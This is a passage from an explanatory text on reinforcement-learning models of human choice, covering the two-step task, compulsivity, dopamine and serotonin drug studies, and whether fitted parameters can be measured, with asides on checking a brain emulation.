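The two kinds of control differ most clearly after a rare transition. Suppose the player chooses the symbol that usually leads to pink, lands on blue instead, and wins. A model-free chooser tends to repeat the first-stage choice because it ended in a reward. A model-based chooser tends to switch to the other first-stage symbol because it is more likely to lead back to blue.

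In the fitted model, the model-based value of a first-stage symbol is the value of each screen multiplied by the chance of reaching it:

Q_MB = P(pink) × V(pink) + P(blue) × V(blue)

Here V is the value of the better symbol on that screen. The model-free value, Q_MF, comes from the learning rule used in earlier sections. The player's choice depends on a mixture of the two:

Q = w·Q_MB + (1 − w)·Q_MF

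The model-based weight, w, is the share of control that is model-based. At w = 1 the player chooses only by planning, and at w = 0 only from stored values.

Suppose the better symbol on each screen is worth 0.5 and the worse one 0.2. Both first-stage symbols have a model-free value of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.4. The player reaches blue by the rare route, picks the better symbol and wins one point, which raises that symbol's value to 0.7. The model-free value of the first-stage choice also rises to 0.7, while the alternative stays at 0.5. The model-based values are 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the first-stage symbol just chosen and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64 for the alternative. The player will therefore favour switching only if w is above about 0.71.

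The table gives the probability of repeating the first choice after each kind of trial, with an inverse temperature of 5. (It assumes that the final outcome updates the first choice directly. In the full model, the arrival of a good or bad screen also counts as a small surprise.)

| Last trial | Model-free only (w = 0) | Model-based only (w = 1) | Mixture (w = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | 73% | 60% | 68% |
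| Rare screen, win | 73% | 40% | 61% |
| Usual screen, no win | 27% | 40% | 32% |
| Rare screen, no win | 27% | 60% | 39% |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 healthy adults on 201 trials each. As a group, the volunteers were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but this effect was weaker after a rare transition, as in the last column. A mixture of model-based and model-free control explained their choices better than either alone. The median model-based weight was 0.39, and the middle half of volunteers ranged from 0.29 to 0.59.

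Because w is a share, a low value can mean weak model-based control, strong model-free control, or both. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by estimating the two influences separately. They measure model-free control by how much a win affects the chance of repeating the first choice, and model-based control by how much the transition changes that effect.

An emulation with too low a model-based weight could seem normal while its circumstances stayed the same, since habits and plans usually lead to the same actions in a familiar setting. But an emulated person's circumstances might change enormously on the first day. Many outcomes they used to work for, such as food, could lose their value, and with too little model-based control they might keep pursuing them anyway.

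### Compulsivity in the general population

In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) used the two-step task to test whether weak model-based control goes with compulsive symptoms specifically or with mental illness in general. They recruited people online in the United States without selecting for any diagnosis. In a first group of 548, model-based control was 14 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), but was unrelated to depression or anxiety. The OCD result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), so the researchers used it to work out how many people a second experiment would need.

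The second group of 1,413 people filled in nine questionnaires with 209 items in total. The researchers used factor analysis to find sets of items that tended to rise and fall together, without looking at how people had played the game. They found three factors, which they named anxious-depression, compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, and social withdrawal. The compulsive factor drew mainly on the questionnaires about OCD, eating disorders and alcohol. It included obsessions and preoccupations as well as repeated acts.

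Model-based control was 17 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in the compulsive factor, a larger difference than for any single questionnaire. Neither of the other factors predicted weaker model-based control. The analysis adjusted for age, gender and IQ, which also affected performance.

The link is weak despite the 17 per cent figure, because people differ so much on this task. The reported test statistic corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.1, so compulsivity would account for only about 1 per cent of those differences. Older participants had weaker model-based control than younger ones but fewer symptoms of every kind, so a low model-based weight is not enough to make someone compulsive.

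The model-free measure was not related to any of the questionnaires. This suggests that compulsive people plan less, not that rewards reinforce their actions more strongly. Gillan and colleagues are cautious about ruling out stronger reinforcement. In an earlier study, people with weak model-based control on the two-step task were more likely to keep working for a devalued outcome, but the model-free measure did not predict this. The task may be too short to capture habits that build up over months or years.

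### Compulsive disorders

Studies of patients have found similar results. In *Disorders of compulsivity*, Voon, Derbyshire and colleagues (2014) gave the two-step task to several patient groups and compared each with healthy people of similar age and gender.

| Group | Number of patients | Average model-based weight | Average in matched healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity with binge eating | 31 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
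| OCD | 32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Methamphetamine dependence | 22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Alcohol dependence | 30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Obesity without binge eating | 31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The model-based weight was lower in the first three groups, by between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. Each difference was only narrowly statistically significant, and many patients had a higher model-based weight than the average healthy person. Carelessness does not seem to be the reason, since the groups did not differ in inverse temperature at the first stage. Obesity does not explain the result for patients with binge eating, since their model-based weight was lower than that of other obese people.

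The alcohol-dependent patients, who had all stopped drinking, were the exception. Those abstinent for longer had a higher model-based weight. Model-based control may recover after someone stops drinking, or people with more of it may find it easier to stay sober. Because Voon and colleagues tested everyone only once, they could not tell whether a low weight makes people vulnerable to these disorders or results from them.

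If weak model-based control is specific to compulsion, it should follow the symptom more closely than the diagnosis. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* tested this in 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Self-reported compulsivity predicted weak model-based control better than diagnosis did. This supports the finding in the general population and makes it less likely that the link comes from the distress of being ill, which patients with either diagnosis share.

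The patient studies don't show whether planning is too weak or habits are too strong. The binge-eating rats had unusual activity in a part of the striatum associated with habits, whereas patients with binge eating had smaller volumes in the caudate and medial orbitofrontal cortex, regions associated with planning. A 2026 review, *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, suggests that the two explanations are compatible, because weaker planning may leave more decisions to habit. Someone repairing an emulation would still need to know whether to strengthen one circuit or weaken another.

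### Levodopa and the balance of control

Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, made people's choices more model-based. They gave 18 healthy men 150 milligrams of levodopa on one day and a placebo on another. The model-based weight was higher on levodopa in 14 of them, while their learning rate and inverse temperature did not change significantly. Dopamine's prediction error trains the stored values used in model-free control, so the drug might have been expected to have the opposite effect. A possible explanation is that dopamine also supports working memory, which helps people keep a plan in mind.

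Studies of Parkinson's disease also link dopamine to model-based control. In one experiment described in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, patients with more severe disease did worse on a devaluation test. In another, by Sharp and colleagues, patients who had stopped their dopamine medication had weaker model-based control than healthy people, and medication restored it. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* treats this as support for the levodopa result.

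But a larger experiment in healthy people did not replicate it. *L-DOPA Reduces Model-Free Control of Behavior by Attenuating the Transfer of Value* (Kroemer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) tested 65 people on levodopa and placebo and found no overall effect on the model-based weight (p = 0.94). Levodopa instead weakened the effect of rewards. A win raised the odds of repeating the first choice by 117 per cent on placebo and by 92 per cent on levodopa. Levodopa also made second-stage choices more random. It did not change learning rates or the brain's responses to prediction errors, so the volunteers seem to have learned as usual but acted less on what they had learned.

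Differences between the volunteers may partly explain the conflict. Wunderlich and colleagues had tested young men, whereas Kroemer and colleagues recruited a broader sample of adults. In that sample, levodopa did increase model-based control in people with high working memory capacity. The experiment was not mainly designed to test this, but the version published in 2019 reports it too. If this finding is right, the same error in an emulation's dopamine could change how much one emulated person plans and have little effect on another.

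A third experiment suggests that dopamine may affect how model-based and model-free control cooperate more than the balance between them. Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, tested 62 people with a treasure hunt in which each vehicle visited two destinations. Levodopa did not significantly change model-based or model-free choice. On some trials, an unseen ghost picked one of two vehicles, and players could work out which one from the destinations it visited. On levodopa, they were better at crediting the reward to that vehicle. Planning can therefore help to train stored values, an interaction that a single weight w cannot represent.

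### Planning with the wrong map

All these studies of the balance between model-based and model-free control assume that people understand the game. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that many do not. When they gave more detailed instructions, players made mainly model-based choices, with little if any sign of model-free control. They also showed with simulations that someone who plans from a wrong idea of the game can appear to use a mixture of both.

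A player might think that the odds of reaching each screen keep changing, and so expect a symbol to lead wherever it led last time. If the rare route takes this player to blue and they win, they choose the same symbol again to get back there. If they don't win, they choose the other symbol to avoid blue. They are planning on every trial, but their choices match the model-free column of the table.

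According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a summary of the same work, people often misunderstand the task. The original volunteers were told that each first-stage symbol led more often to one screen, but had to find out which. Later researchers used a story about magic carpets to explain the rules. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* (2023), for example, describes a tutorial followed by a seven-question quiz and practice trials. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) also concluded that model-based choice depends mainly on explicit knowledge of the task's structure.

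This is a serious problem for any claim that the two-step task measures habits. It is less damaging to the link with compulsivity, which involved only the model-based measure. Compulsive people did choose differently, but this may be because they misunderstood the game rather than because they failed to plan. Gillan and colleagues made everyone pass a three-question test of the rules before playing, and sent those who failed back to the instructions. This should have removed the worst misunderstandings, although someone could pass and still misunderstand how the transitions work.

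Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, report that people's mouse movements can reveal knowledge of a task's structure that their choices do not use. These people may not think planning is worth the effort. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original two-step task gives people little incentive to plan. A low model-based weight might then reflect the effort costs discussed in connection with apathy.

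The treasure hunt tests this more directly. Players had extensive training on which vehicles went where. On some trials, both vehicles on offer went to the same destination, so a reward found there on the previous trial gave no reason to prefer either. Players were still more likely to repeat their previous choice if they had found a reward there. Good instructions therefore do not remove model-free control from every task, even if they nearly do so in the other one.

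An experiment could settle some of the disagreement by giving compulsive and non-compulsive people the detailed instructions, checking what each person believes about the transitions, and rewarding planning. If compulsive people still planned less, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation. The measurements would also have to be reliable enough to compare individuals. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues tried to achieve this by modelling reaction times as well as choices (*Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, 2019).

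The same doubt would apply to an emulation that seemed to choose by habit after moving to an unfamiliar virtual world. Its model-based weight might be too low, or it might be planning well from a wrong idea of how that world works. A good explanation of the world could fix the second problem but not the first.

### Compulsion, habit, impulsivity and desire

Gillan and colleagues use compulsivity to mean a loss of control over repeated behaviour that harms the person. A person with a compulsion may notice what they are doing, want to stop, and still carry on. Most habits are not compulsions. Someone who sets off for their old office on the first day of a new job is acting out of habit, but turns round when they notice.

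Some compulsions may not be habits. A woman who washes her hands forty times a day because she believes it prevents a fatal infection is pursuing an outcome she wants. If she stopped believing washing worked, she might stop washing. In that case the problem is her belief, and the washing would count as goal-directed in a devaluation test.

Asking her for her reasons might not settle the matter. Gillan and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients with OCD afterwards made up reasons for their habitual responses. They suggest that someone who keeps feeling an urge to wash may conclude that they are worried about hygiene. An emulation with a faulty balance between model-based and model-free control could similarly develop a sincere concern about germs that the original person never had.

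Impulsivity is a tendency to act without thinking about the consequences. An impulsive shopper might buy an expensive coat on sight and never do it again, whereas a compulsive shopper keeps buying coats they do not need. A person can be both impulsive and compulsive. In the 2016 study, people with higher impulsivity scores also had weaker model-based control, but most of the impulsivity items were only weakly related to the compulsive factor. Some of the impulsivity items that best predicted weak model-based control were about disliking puzzles and complex problems, so people who scored high on them may have found the game boring.

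A strong desire can also look compulsive from outside. A violinist who practises for six hours a day may give up much of the rest of her life to do so, but she is glad that she wants to practise. She would probably stop if she lost interest in playing well, so outcome devaluation could distinguish her desire from a habit, though not from the craving of a smoker who wishes he did not want nicotine. The smoker still wants the outcome, so smoking to get it is not a failure of model-based control.

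Researchers cannot draw this distinction with the two-step task either, because it measures how people pursue a reward and not whether they approve of wanting it. They would have to ask the smoker and the violinist whether each would keep the desire if given the choice. Someone checking an emulation would need to ask it the same question and know how the original person would have answered.

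## Whether each neuromodulator controls one parameter

In the experiments described so far, levodopa has made people respond faster to rewards, gamble more for gains and, in one study, plan more. A serotonin drug made people less put off by effort, and lowering serotonin made some volunteers less patient. These effects don't seem to fit neatly with Doya's suggestion that each neuromodulator sets a single quantity. Whether the suggestion is right affects what to expect from an emulation with too little serotonin. If serotonin sets only the discount factor, the emulation should be impatient but otherwise unaffected.

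### Drug effects in healthy people

The broadest evidence comes from the 2025 meta-analysis by Mkrtchian and colleagues, which combined 102 placebo-controlled studies in healthy volunteers. Each study raised or lowered dopamine or serotonin and measured behaviour on a task with rewards or punishments. Because the tasks used different measures, such as reaction time and percentage of correct choices, the researchers converted each result to a standardised mean difference. This is the average score on the drug minus the average on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.3 means that a randomly chosen person on the drug would outscore one on placebo about 58 per cent of the time.

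The table shows the estimated effects of raising each neuromodulator, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Component of behaviour | Raising dopamine | Raising serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning or sensitivity | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Vigour in pursuing rewards | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | No clear effect |
| Reward discounting | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |
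| Punishment learning or sensitivity | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| Aversive Pavlovian processes | No clear effect | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.53) |

A negative effect on discounting means that a delay or an effort took less away from a reward's value. Both neuromodulators therefore seem to make people more willing to wait or work for a larger reward. Aversive Pavlovian processes are reflexes such as holding back when a punishment threatens, even if acting would be better. The serotonin figure for these comes only from six studies that tested the same people on the drug and on placebo. The main analysis, which had to leave out some of those studies, found no clear effect.

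Each neuromodulator affects several components, and both affect discounting. But one parameter can influence several components. If dopamine only raised reward sensitivity, ρ, people would choose the better option more often and act faster, and their discounting could appear to change. As an illustration, suppose someone with a discount factor, γ, of 0.9 and an inverse temperature of 0.5 chooses between 10 points now and 20 after five steps. Doubling ρ raises the probability that they wait from 71 to 86 per cent, although γ is the same. If their γ were 0.8, doubling ρ would lower the probability from 15 to 3 per cent. A researcher could therefore test this explanation by checking whether dopamine makes patient people more patient and impatient people less patient.

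Serotonin's effects are harder to reduce to one parameter. A change in γ could explain the effect on discounting, and Mkrtchian and colleagues note that all the serotonin studies in this category used delays, whereas the dopamine studies also used effort. But γ has no obvious role in learning from immediate punishment.

The meta-analysis also cannot show which parameters changed, because it pools learning with sensitivity. Few of the studies fitted a learning rate and a sensitivity separately. In those that did, serotonin seemed to raise the learning rate for punishments but lower sensitivity to them, and dopamine showed no clear pattern. So the dopamine effect of 0.26 does not settle the main question about anhedonia, which was whether dopamine changes how fast people learn from rewards or how much rewards count.

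Even the contrast between dopamine and serotonin is uncertain. Raising dopamine improved reward processing overall by 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28), while the estimate for serotonin was 0.02 (−0.33 to 0.36). Serotonin's interval is wide enough that its true effect could be as large as dopamine's or larger. Few studies have compared the two directly, and some studies with disappointing results for dopamine and reward appear to have gone unpublished.

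### Why one dose can have opposite effects

To combine the studies, Mkrtchian and colleagues had to decide which drugs raise dopamine, which is difficult because a drug's effect can reverse with dose. A low dose of a drug that activates dopamine receptors, such as the pramipexole in the 2013 reanalysis of anhedonia, may act mainly on autoreceptors, the receptors through which dopamine neurons restrain their own activity. A higher dose also directly activates the receptors on other neurons, which has the opposite effect. Drugs that block dopamine receptors can reverse too, raising dopamine release at low doses.

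The meta-analysis therefore counted some activating drugs, when given at low doses, as lowering dopamine. If such a drug made learning worse, that counted as evidence that dopamine improves learning. When the researchers repeated the analysis with every drug classified by its usual action, the effects on reward learning and discounting became negligible, but the effect on vigour remained. The autoreceptor explanation is plausible, but two of the three dopamine effects in the table depend on it, and most behavioural studies do not test it by measuring dopamine release.

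A dose can also have opposite effects in two people because they start with different amounts of dopamine. Many researchers think that performance follows an inverted U, in which both too little and too much dopamine are harmful. A simple illustrative version is

performance = 1 − 4(d − 0.5)²

where d is the dopamine level and 0.5 is the best one. A drug that adds 0.2 takes one person from 0.3 to 0.5, and their performance rises from 0.84 to 1. It takes another person from 0.5 to 0.7, and their performance falls from 1 to 0.84. The average effect is zero, although the drug changed both people considerably. Some of the small averages in the meta-analysis could hide differences like these.

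Andrew Westbrook and colleagues found evidence for part of this curve in 2020. They used brain scans to estimate how much dopamine volunteers could make in one part of the striatum, then offered them money to do a hard version of a memory task. Methylphenidate, which slows the removal of dopamine, made people with a low capacity more willing to do it, but not people with a high capacity. This shows that the starting level matters, but it does not show the downward half of the curve, in which extra dopamine makes things worse.

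The inverted U also makes it easy to explain away results that don't fit. If a drug has no effect, or an unexpected one, researchers can always suggest that the volunteers started too near the top of the curve. To test the idea properly, they need to measure each person's dopamine beforehand and predict who will improve.

Because of this curve, an engineer cannot tell from performance alone whether an emulation has too little dopamine or too much. Emulations with dopamine levels of 0.3 and 0.7 both perform at 0.84, but the first needs more dopamine and the second needs less. Raising the level in both would repair the first and make the second much worse.

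### Dopamine as a signal of causes

The argument so far relies on the assumption that dopamine bursts carry a reward prediction error. Several research groups now dispute this, or think it is only part of what dopamine does. If they are right, dopamine gain may be the wrong way to describe the effect of a change in dopamine.

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues made the most direct challenge. In their model, ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back to see what came before it, instead of learning to predict forward from a cue. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises the model's account of dopamine as conveying a causal association rather than a prediction error.

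Suppose a tone sounds ten times an hour and a drop of juice always follows. An experimenter then adds ten drops an hour without the tone. Juice still follows every tone, but the tone now comes before only half of the drops. To a learner that looks back from each drop for its cause, the tone now seems a less likely cause. Animals do respond less to a cue after this change, but a learner that looks forward from the tone to the juice could behave the same way, because the extra drops make juice more likely at any moment and the tone therefore adds less information.

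Qian and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by announcing the extra juice with a second cue. The original tone still comes before only half the drops, so retrospective learning should weaken its association with juice as much as before. But the second cue now predicts the extra juice, so a forward-looking learner's response to the tone should weaken less. The second cue did protect the response to the tone, which favours prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike. Every drop would then follow a cue of the same general kind, which would protect the association. The reply is reasonable, but it adds an assumption to the theory that needs its own test, for instance with two cues that animals are unlikely to confuse.

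A second line of evidence concerns the speed of learning. According to *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a mouse that gets 60 rewards in an hour would learn a cue's value almost completely, while one that gets six would learn less than half of it. In the experiments, mice learned the same amount in a given time however many rewards they got. A model of backward-looking learning explains this result. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, also argue that timing is central, but in their account behaviour depends on how much a cue reveals about when the reward will come.

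If the proportional rule holds in people, a learning rate fitted to a game with a reward every few seconds depends partly on how often the game gives rewards. That rate would be far too low for an emulated person whose rewards come hours apart.

There is also new evidence for prediction errors. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes experiments that activated Go neurons in part of the striatum and recorded how dopamine neurons responded. If the Go neurons represent value, holding their activity steady should hold V constant. With no reward, the prediction error is then

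γV − V = −(1 − γ)V

which is slightly negative, and more so when V is large. At a γ of 0.9, for example, it is −0.1 for a value of 1 and −0.2 for a value of 2. The dopamine response did settle below its resting level during long stimulation, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. This is good evidence that the circuit can compute a prediction error, although it does not show that all learning depends on one. It also suggests that the wiring between the striatum and the dopamine neurons helps to set γ, the parameter that Doya assigned to serotonin.

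On the causal account, a stronger dopamine signal would make people more ready to link a reward to whatever came before it, but would not directly make benefits count for more than costs. A gambler with too much dopamine might become convinced that a particular machine or a lucky shirt brings wins, and bet more as a result. Correcting the dopamine signal might not remove that belief.

Dopamine may also help animals learn about events unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, before either was linked to food. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. This kind of learning could build the knowledge that model-based control uses. An emulation with a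 faulty dopamine signal might therefore plan badly because it had learned incorrectly which events predict which, even if it valued every outcome correctly.

### Dopamine that reinforces repetition

In some parts of the brain, dopamine seems to train habits regardless of reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied mice that heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part. Dopamine there rose on one side of the brain when a mouse moved towards the other side, and hardly responded to rewards, even when they were larger or smaller than expected.

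The size of the rise depended on how predictable the movement was. It shrank as mice learned which way to go after each sound, and grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues call this signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and the action that the situation led it to predict. If H is how strongly a sound predicts a movement, on a scale from 0 to 1, a simplified learning rule is

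H ← H + α(1 − H)

The rule does not include reward. With α at 0.5, H rises from 0 to 0.5 after one repetition and to 0.75 after a second, whether or not either movement was rewarded.

To test whether mice learn from the signal, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in this region as mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the same movement after the same kind of sound. But they did not seek out a place where they received the stimulation, so it does not seem to have felt rewarding.

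A system that only repeats past actions cannot discover which action is best. In the researchers' model, ordinary reward learning finds the right action, and the repetition system then stores it. Consistent with this sequence, they found that silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on mice's choices early in training, but that the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

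This matters for compulsion because the model-free control in the two-step task depends on stored values. A habit formed by repetition has no stored value to correct, so disappointment might do little to weaken it. In this region, a higher dopamine gain might speed up habit formation rather than increase attraction to benefits. An emulation with this error could start out with the right preferences but form habits too soon.

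The experiments cover one task in mice. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region also responds to threats. Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in their own mice, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. They also suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may be an action prediction error, but this remains to be tested.

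### Dopamine neurons with different time scales

Other recent work retains the prediction error but proposes that it differs between neurons. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that some dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards steeply and others only slightly. In Masset's 2023 workshop paper of the same title, neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell, not the task. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* also reports that dopamine signals in rats reflect rewards further in the future in the lower part of the striatum than in the upper, outer part.

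A mixture of discount factors could explain why people and animals often discount hyperbolically. Suppose half the neurons have a γ of 0.6 and half have 0.99, and the brain averages their values. The first step of delay removes about 20 per cent of a reward's value. After many steps, the neurons with a γ of 0.6 contribute almost nothing to the average, so each further step removes only about 1 per cent of the remaining value.

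If dopamine neurons differ in this way, changing dopamine gain can change patience without changing any neuron's γ. As an illustration, suppose that with equal weights a reward five steps away keeps 51 per cent of its value. Then 20 points at that delay are worth 10.3, slightly more than 10 points now. If the short-sighted neurons get double weight, the later reward keeps only 37 per cent of its value and is worth 7.4, so the person takes the 10. An emulation could become impatient because its dopamine gain was too high in one part of the striatum, even with normal serotonin.

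Different neurons may also represent different parts of the range of possible rewards, as in the distributional account of depression. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit in the striatum that represents this range as well as the average reward. Amplifying only the neurons that represent large rewards would make a person more optimistic, while amplifying all of them equally would not change the balance among them. A model with a single number for dopamine gain cannot represent this difference.

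### Dopamine and serotonin acting together

Even if researchers knew exactly what dopamine does, its effect might depend on how much serotonin is present. Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025), in *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, bred mice whose dopamine and serotonin neurons they could control separately. They focused on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the lower striatum that receives both chemicals. When a mouse got a reward, dopamine there rose and serotonin fell.

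The researchers then used light to weaken these responses while mice learned that a tone and a flashing light predicted a sweet reward. Weakening only the dopamine rise or only the serotonin fall impaired learning modestly, but weakening both severely disrupted it. Producing both responses artificially was enough to teach mice a new association. In another test, described by Weiler in *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning*, different parts of a box triggered a rise in dopamine, a fall in serotonin, or both, and the mice gathered in the part that triggered both.

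It is unclear which parameter the combined dopamine and serotonin signal controls. The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* reports that mice also drank less sugar water when the researchers weakened both responses. The mice may have found the reward less attractive, which would be a change in reward sensitivity rather than learning.

A later experiment suggests how dopamine and serotonin interact. Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons*, applied each chemical to slices of mouse brain. Dopamine made Go neurons more active and NoGo neurons less active. Serotonin made NoGo neurons more active and had no significant effect on Go neurons.

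To see whether this affects behaviour, the researchers disabled one type of serotonin receptor in either the Go or the NoGo neurons. They gave the mice a small dose of cocaine in a particular place. Cocaine raises both dopamine and serotonin. Mice without the receptor on their NoGo neurons later preferred that place more strongly than controls did. Mice without it on their Go neurons behaved normally. Serotonin acting on NoGo neurons therefore seems to limit how rewarding cocaine is.

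This makes dopamine gain hard to interpret, as a small extension of the OpAL model shows. Let s be the extra weight that serotonin gives to the NoGo strength, N, above its usual level. The score for an action becomes

score = β[(1 + ρ)G − (1 − ρ + s)N]

where ρ is now the dopamine gain. If dopamine is normal (ρ = 0) but serotonin is low (s = −0.5), the score is β(G − 0.5N). If serotonin is normal but dopamine gain is raised to a third, the score is 1.33β(G − 0.5N). The extra factor of 1.33 looks like a higher inverse temperature, so a person with high dopamine gain and a slightly lower β would make exactly the same choices as the person with low serotonin. A researcher who fitted the ordinary model to an emulation that gambled too much could report a high dopamine gain when the real fault was too little serotonin.

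The opposition between dopamine and serotonin may not hold throughout the brain. Ilana Witten, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told The Transmitter that serotonin should promote dopamine activity in another region, the lateral habenula. Robert Malenka, the senior researcher on the mouse experiments, also doubts that his team has found a general principle. Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* that a dopamine drug and a serotonin drug had different but not opposite effects in people.

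The fall in serotonin after a reward also seems to conflict with the earlier recordings in which rewards activated presumed serotonin neurons. Both findings could be true if different serotonin neurons supply different regions. Extra serotonin on NoGo neurons should make people less inclined to act, but volunteers on escitalopram squeezed a grip for longer. The drug raised serotonin throughout their brains, so its effects elsewhere may have outweighed its effect on these neurons. An emulation that adjusted serotonin by the same amount everywhere could not reproduce a rise in one region and a fall in another.

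## Whether a person's parameters can be measured

Someone who wanted to check that an emulation had the right learning rate would first have to measure the original person's. Fitting a model to the person's choices in a game always produces a number, but the number may not mean much. The choices have to contain enough information to determine the parameter's value. The person should get a similar value when they play the game again. If the parameter describes the person and not just the game, it should also carry over to other games. And if it explains a symptom, people with the symptom should have unusual values.

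Researchers often check one of these conditions and assume the others hold. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, checked all four in the same people. They recruited 548 adults in the UK to play five online games, and 115 of them played again two weeks later. In the first game, players chose among four doors whose chances of a gain and a loss kept changing. In the second, they accepted or refused offers of points for sorting digits into odd and even, and some offers required more mental effort than others. In the third, they chose between slot machines with fixed and variable payouts, and in the fourth, between certain amounts and gambles. The fifth, the reward-bias game, was a version of the mouth task from the 2013 reanalysis of anhedonia, with moving dots instead of mouths.

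### Whether choices can fix a parameter

The button game can't separate reward sensitivity from inverse temperature, however many choices a person makes. It can separate the learning rate from inverse temperature, but a short game may not include enough choices to do so.

The table shows three imaginary players in a game where blue always gives one point and orange gives none. Both stored values start at zero, and each player's learning rate times their inverse temperature is 0.5. Each figure is the probability of choosing blue after a given number of blue presses.

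| Player | After 1 press | After 3 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 5 | 62% | 79% | 96% | 99% |
| α = 0.2, β = 2.5 | 62% | 77% | 90% | 92% |
| α = 0.4, β = 1.25 | 62% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

After one press, the stored value of blue equals α, so the next choice depends only on αβ, which is the same for all three players. After many presses, the stored value is close to 1, and choice depends almost entirely on β, the inverse temperature. Early choices therefore mainly tell us about αβ, and late choices about β.

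Chance variation in the late choices can distort both estimates. In 20 late presses, the player with an inverse temperature of 2.5 will choose orange 1.5 times on average, but has about a one-in-five chance of never choosing it. If that happens, the estimate of the inverse temperature will be too high, and the estimate of the learning rate will have to be too low to fit the early choices.

Researchers find out how serious such errors are by testing parameter recovery. They simulate players with known parameter values, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, simulated 100 players in a two-armed bandit, a game much like the one with blue and orange buttons. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.61 for the inverse temperature,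 0.79 for the learning rate from losses, and 0.48 for the learning rate from gains. The learning rate from gains was probably hard to recover because it was high, at about 0.7 on average. After two wins, learning rates of 0.7 and 0.9 give stored values of 0.91 and 0.99, which lead to much the same choices.

Those figures come from fitting each player separately. The correlations rose to 0.84, 0.87 and 0.63 with hierarchical fitting, which estimates everyone's parameters together and pulls unusual values towards the group average. The pull is strongest for players whose choices give little information, so a lucky run late in the game is less likely to produce an extreme estimate.

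Most of the parameters in Pike and colleagues' five games had a recovery above 0.75, which the researchers count as excellent. Reward sensitivity in the reward-bias game had the lowest recovery, at 0.46. Only 40 of that game's 100 trials could lead to a reward, so the choices revealed little about how much rewards mattered to players. This result does not apply directly to the 2013 reanalysis, because Pike and colleagues told players which answer was rewarded more often, whereas players of the original task had to learn it.

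### Good recovery from the wrong model

Parameter recovery tests the fitting procedure, not the model. The simulated players learn exactly as the model describes, so the test can't show whether real players learn in some other way.

In a game where each picture has its own correct key, people can often just remember which key worked last time. Anne Collins and Michael Frank argued in 2012 that some of what looks like reinforcement learning in such games is really working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind for a short time. They varied the number of pictures people had to learn at once. Working memory holds only a few items, so it should help less when there are more pictures.

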